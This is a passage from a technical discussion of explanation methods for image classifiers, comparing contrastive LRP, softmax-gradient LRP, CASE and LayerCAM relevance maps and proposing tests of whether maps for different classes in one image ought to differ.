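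The method did poorly both when the target filled the whole image and when it was a minor part of the scene. For example, in a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the penalties from the other classes overwhelmed the target.

### What the subtraction explains

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" An ordinary relevance map addresses the first question and a contrastive map addresses the second, so both can be correct even when they assign different relevance to the same pixel.

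Suppose a network with only two classes, "zebra" and "horse", classifies a picture of a zebra wearing a saddle. The legs add 4 to both scores, the stripes add 3 to "zebra", and the saddle adds 1 to "horse", so the scores are 7 for "zebra" and 5 for "horse".

| Feature | Contribution to "zebra" | Contribution to the difference between the scores | CLRP1 before negatives are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
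| Legs | 4 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Stripes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Saddle | 0 | −1 | −1.4 |

Removing the legs lowers the zebra score from 7 to 3 but leaves the difference between the scores at 2. A map that assigns no relevance to the legs is therefore faithful to the difference but not to the zebra score.

The last column also wrongly shows the legs as counting against "zebra". The legs make up 4/7 of the zebra score and 4/5 of the horse score, but CLRP1 gives both classes the same total of 7, so it computes 4 − 5.6 = −1.6. The softmax-gradient version has the same fault because its starting values also leave out the size of the class scores. With LRP-0, subtracting two maps that start from the classes' own scores would give the middle column exactly, but the result would be as noisy as the gradient.

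Iwana and colleagues present one picture, of a spider in its web, as a success. The spider disappears almost completely from the map for "spider web". But a network could well use the spider as evidence for "spider web". If the spider supports a spider class even more strongly, subtraction still removes it, and the map doesn't show that the spider raised the score for the web.

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found a related conflict with Grad-CAM-type methods. CASE takes the gradient for the target class and removes its component along the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with the target. To test sensitivity to the class, they measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two highest-scoring classes. On VGG-19, CASE's typical overlap was significantly below one half, but LayerCAM's was not. However, covering the top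 pixels lowered the network's confidence more for LayerCAM (0.154) than for CASE (0.132), so the features that distinguish a class may not be the ones that contribute most to its score.

Maps can also have low overlap without being faithful. Two random maps would share about 5% of their top pixels and easily pass the test.

Contrastive questions make even less sense if a network can assign several labels to one image. Such a network usually has a separate probability for each class, so the probability of "zebra" does not depend on the elephant score. Every penalty in step 3 is then zero, and softmax-gradient LRP reduces to ordinary LRP with a different overall scale. CLRP would still run, but its map would be an answer to why the picture shows a zebra rather than an elephant, when it shows both.

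### Should maps for different classes differ?

Arras and colleagues doubt that an ordinary ImageNet classifier's maps for different classes should differ much, because only its final layer treats the classes differently. In their view, similar maps may be faithful, and the call for class-discriminative maps is "slightly overstated". They make an exception for networks trained to give several labels.

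Shared processing can't be what separates the two kinds of network, because a network with several labels also runs the same computation for every class up to its output layer. The difference lies in how the last layer weights the shared features. If some features respond only to zebras and others only to elephants, the zebra score can depend on the zebra alone even though the network has processed both animals. Experiments by Gairola and colleagues support this. When they retrained only the last layer of frozen networks, the shared processing stayed the same, but LRP put far more of its positive relevance on the correct photograph.

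Kohlbrenner and colleagues also disagree with Arras and colleagues. They conclude from the composite maps of a cat and a dog that VGG-16 learned to tell the two apart in one picture without any training on several labels. That conclusion relies on the maps whose faithfulness is in question. However, in the grid tests with methods that hide parts of the image, most of the positive evidence for a class came from its own photograph, which also suggests this.

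Some networks may separate objects less well, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows a picture of a cat and a dog in which CLIP's activation map for "cat" also covers the dog, and concludes that CLIP hardly encodes the objects separately. In pictures dominated by a plane, motorcycle or bus, the map for "person" avoided the vehicle and highlighted odd places. These findings fit a network that mixes objects, but the evidence again comes from maps.

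Networks that average over positions before a linear last layer, such as ResNet-50, allow a more direct look. If a_p is the vector of features at position *p*, and w and b are the weights and bias for "zebra", then

zebra score = average over all positions of (w·a_p + b)

Every position therefore has its own zebra score, and one can check without an attribution method whether that score is high on the zebra and low on the elephant. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) analyses the network in this way and applies LRP to the scores of single positions. Its results also suggest that what is visible in one place can change the class scores in another, so a score's position alone is not enough to tell what produced it. For "jacamar", a tropical bird, the rate at which background positions predicted the class rose from 33.3% to 71.8% when the bird was covered. This is an extreme case, the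 largest increase among the classes listed, and the covering may have had effects of its own.

A deeper classifier on top of a frozen network may help relevance maps separate the objects in an image. Gairola and colleagues tested classifiers of one to three layers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several labelled objects. With B-cos layers, more depth improved both recognition and the share of positive relevance inside the boxes of the class being explained. With ordinary layers, that share also rose on COCO, but localisation in grids of ImageNet photographs got worse. They suspect that a single linear layer can't fully separate the classes because they share features in the frozen network. The box score can penalise a faithful map, since evidence for a class may lie outside its box, as when a rider is evidence for "horse".

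Telling an insensitive method from an insensitive network requires removing each object in turn and recording the scores of both classes. For example, if removing the zebra lowers the zebra score by 8 and the elephant score by 1, and removing the elephant does the reverse, the network distinguishes the animals, so nearly identical maps are the method's fault. If removing either animal lowers both scores by about 4, the network does not distinguish them, and similar maps are faithful. If the image contains two zebras, the test also needs a version with both removed, because one zebra may be enough for a high score. Rendered scenes suit this test best, for the same reasons as in the tests that remove parts of rendered birds.

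Each map must then be compared with the measured effects. If the two maps are compared only with each other, noise scores well, and if the test checks only which relevance is larger, a tiny difference is enough to score well. The contrastivity test on the rendered birds, which *ConEx* (2026) calls target sensitivity, has the second problem. If A and B in the toy network were the two pairs of shared parts, the positive-only maps would get a perfect score with a difference of 0.8 percentage points.
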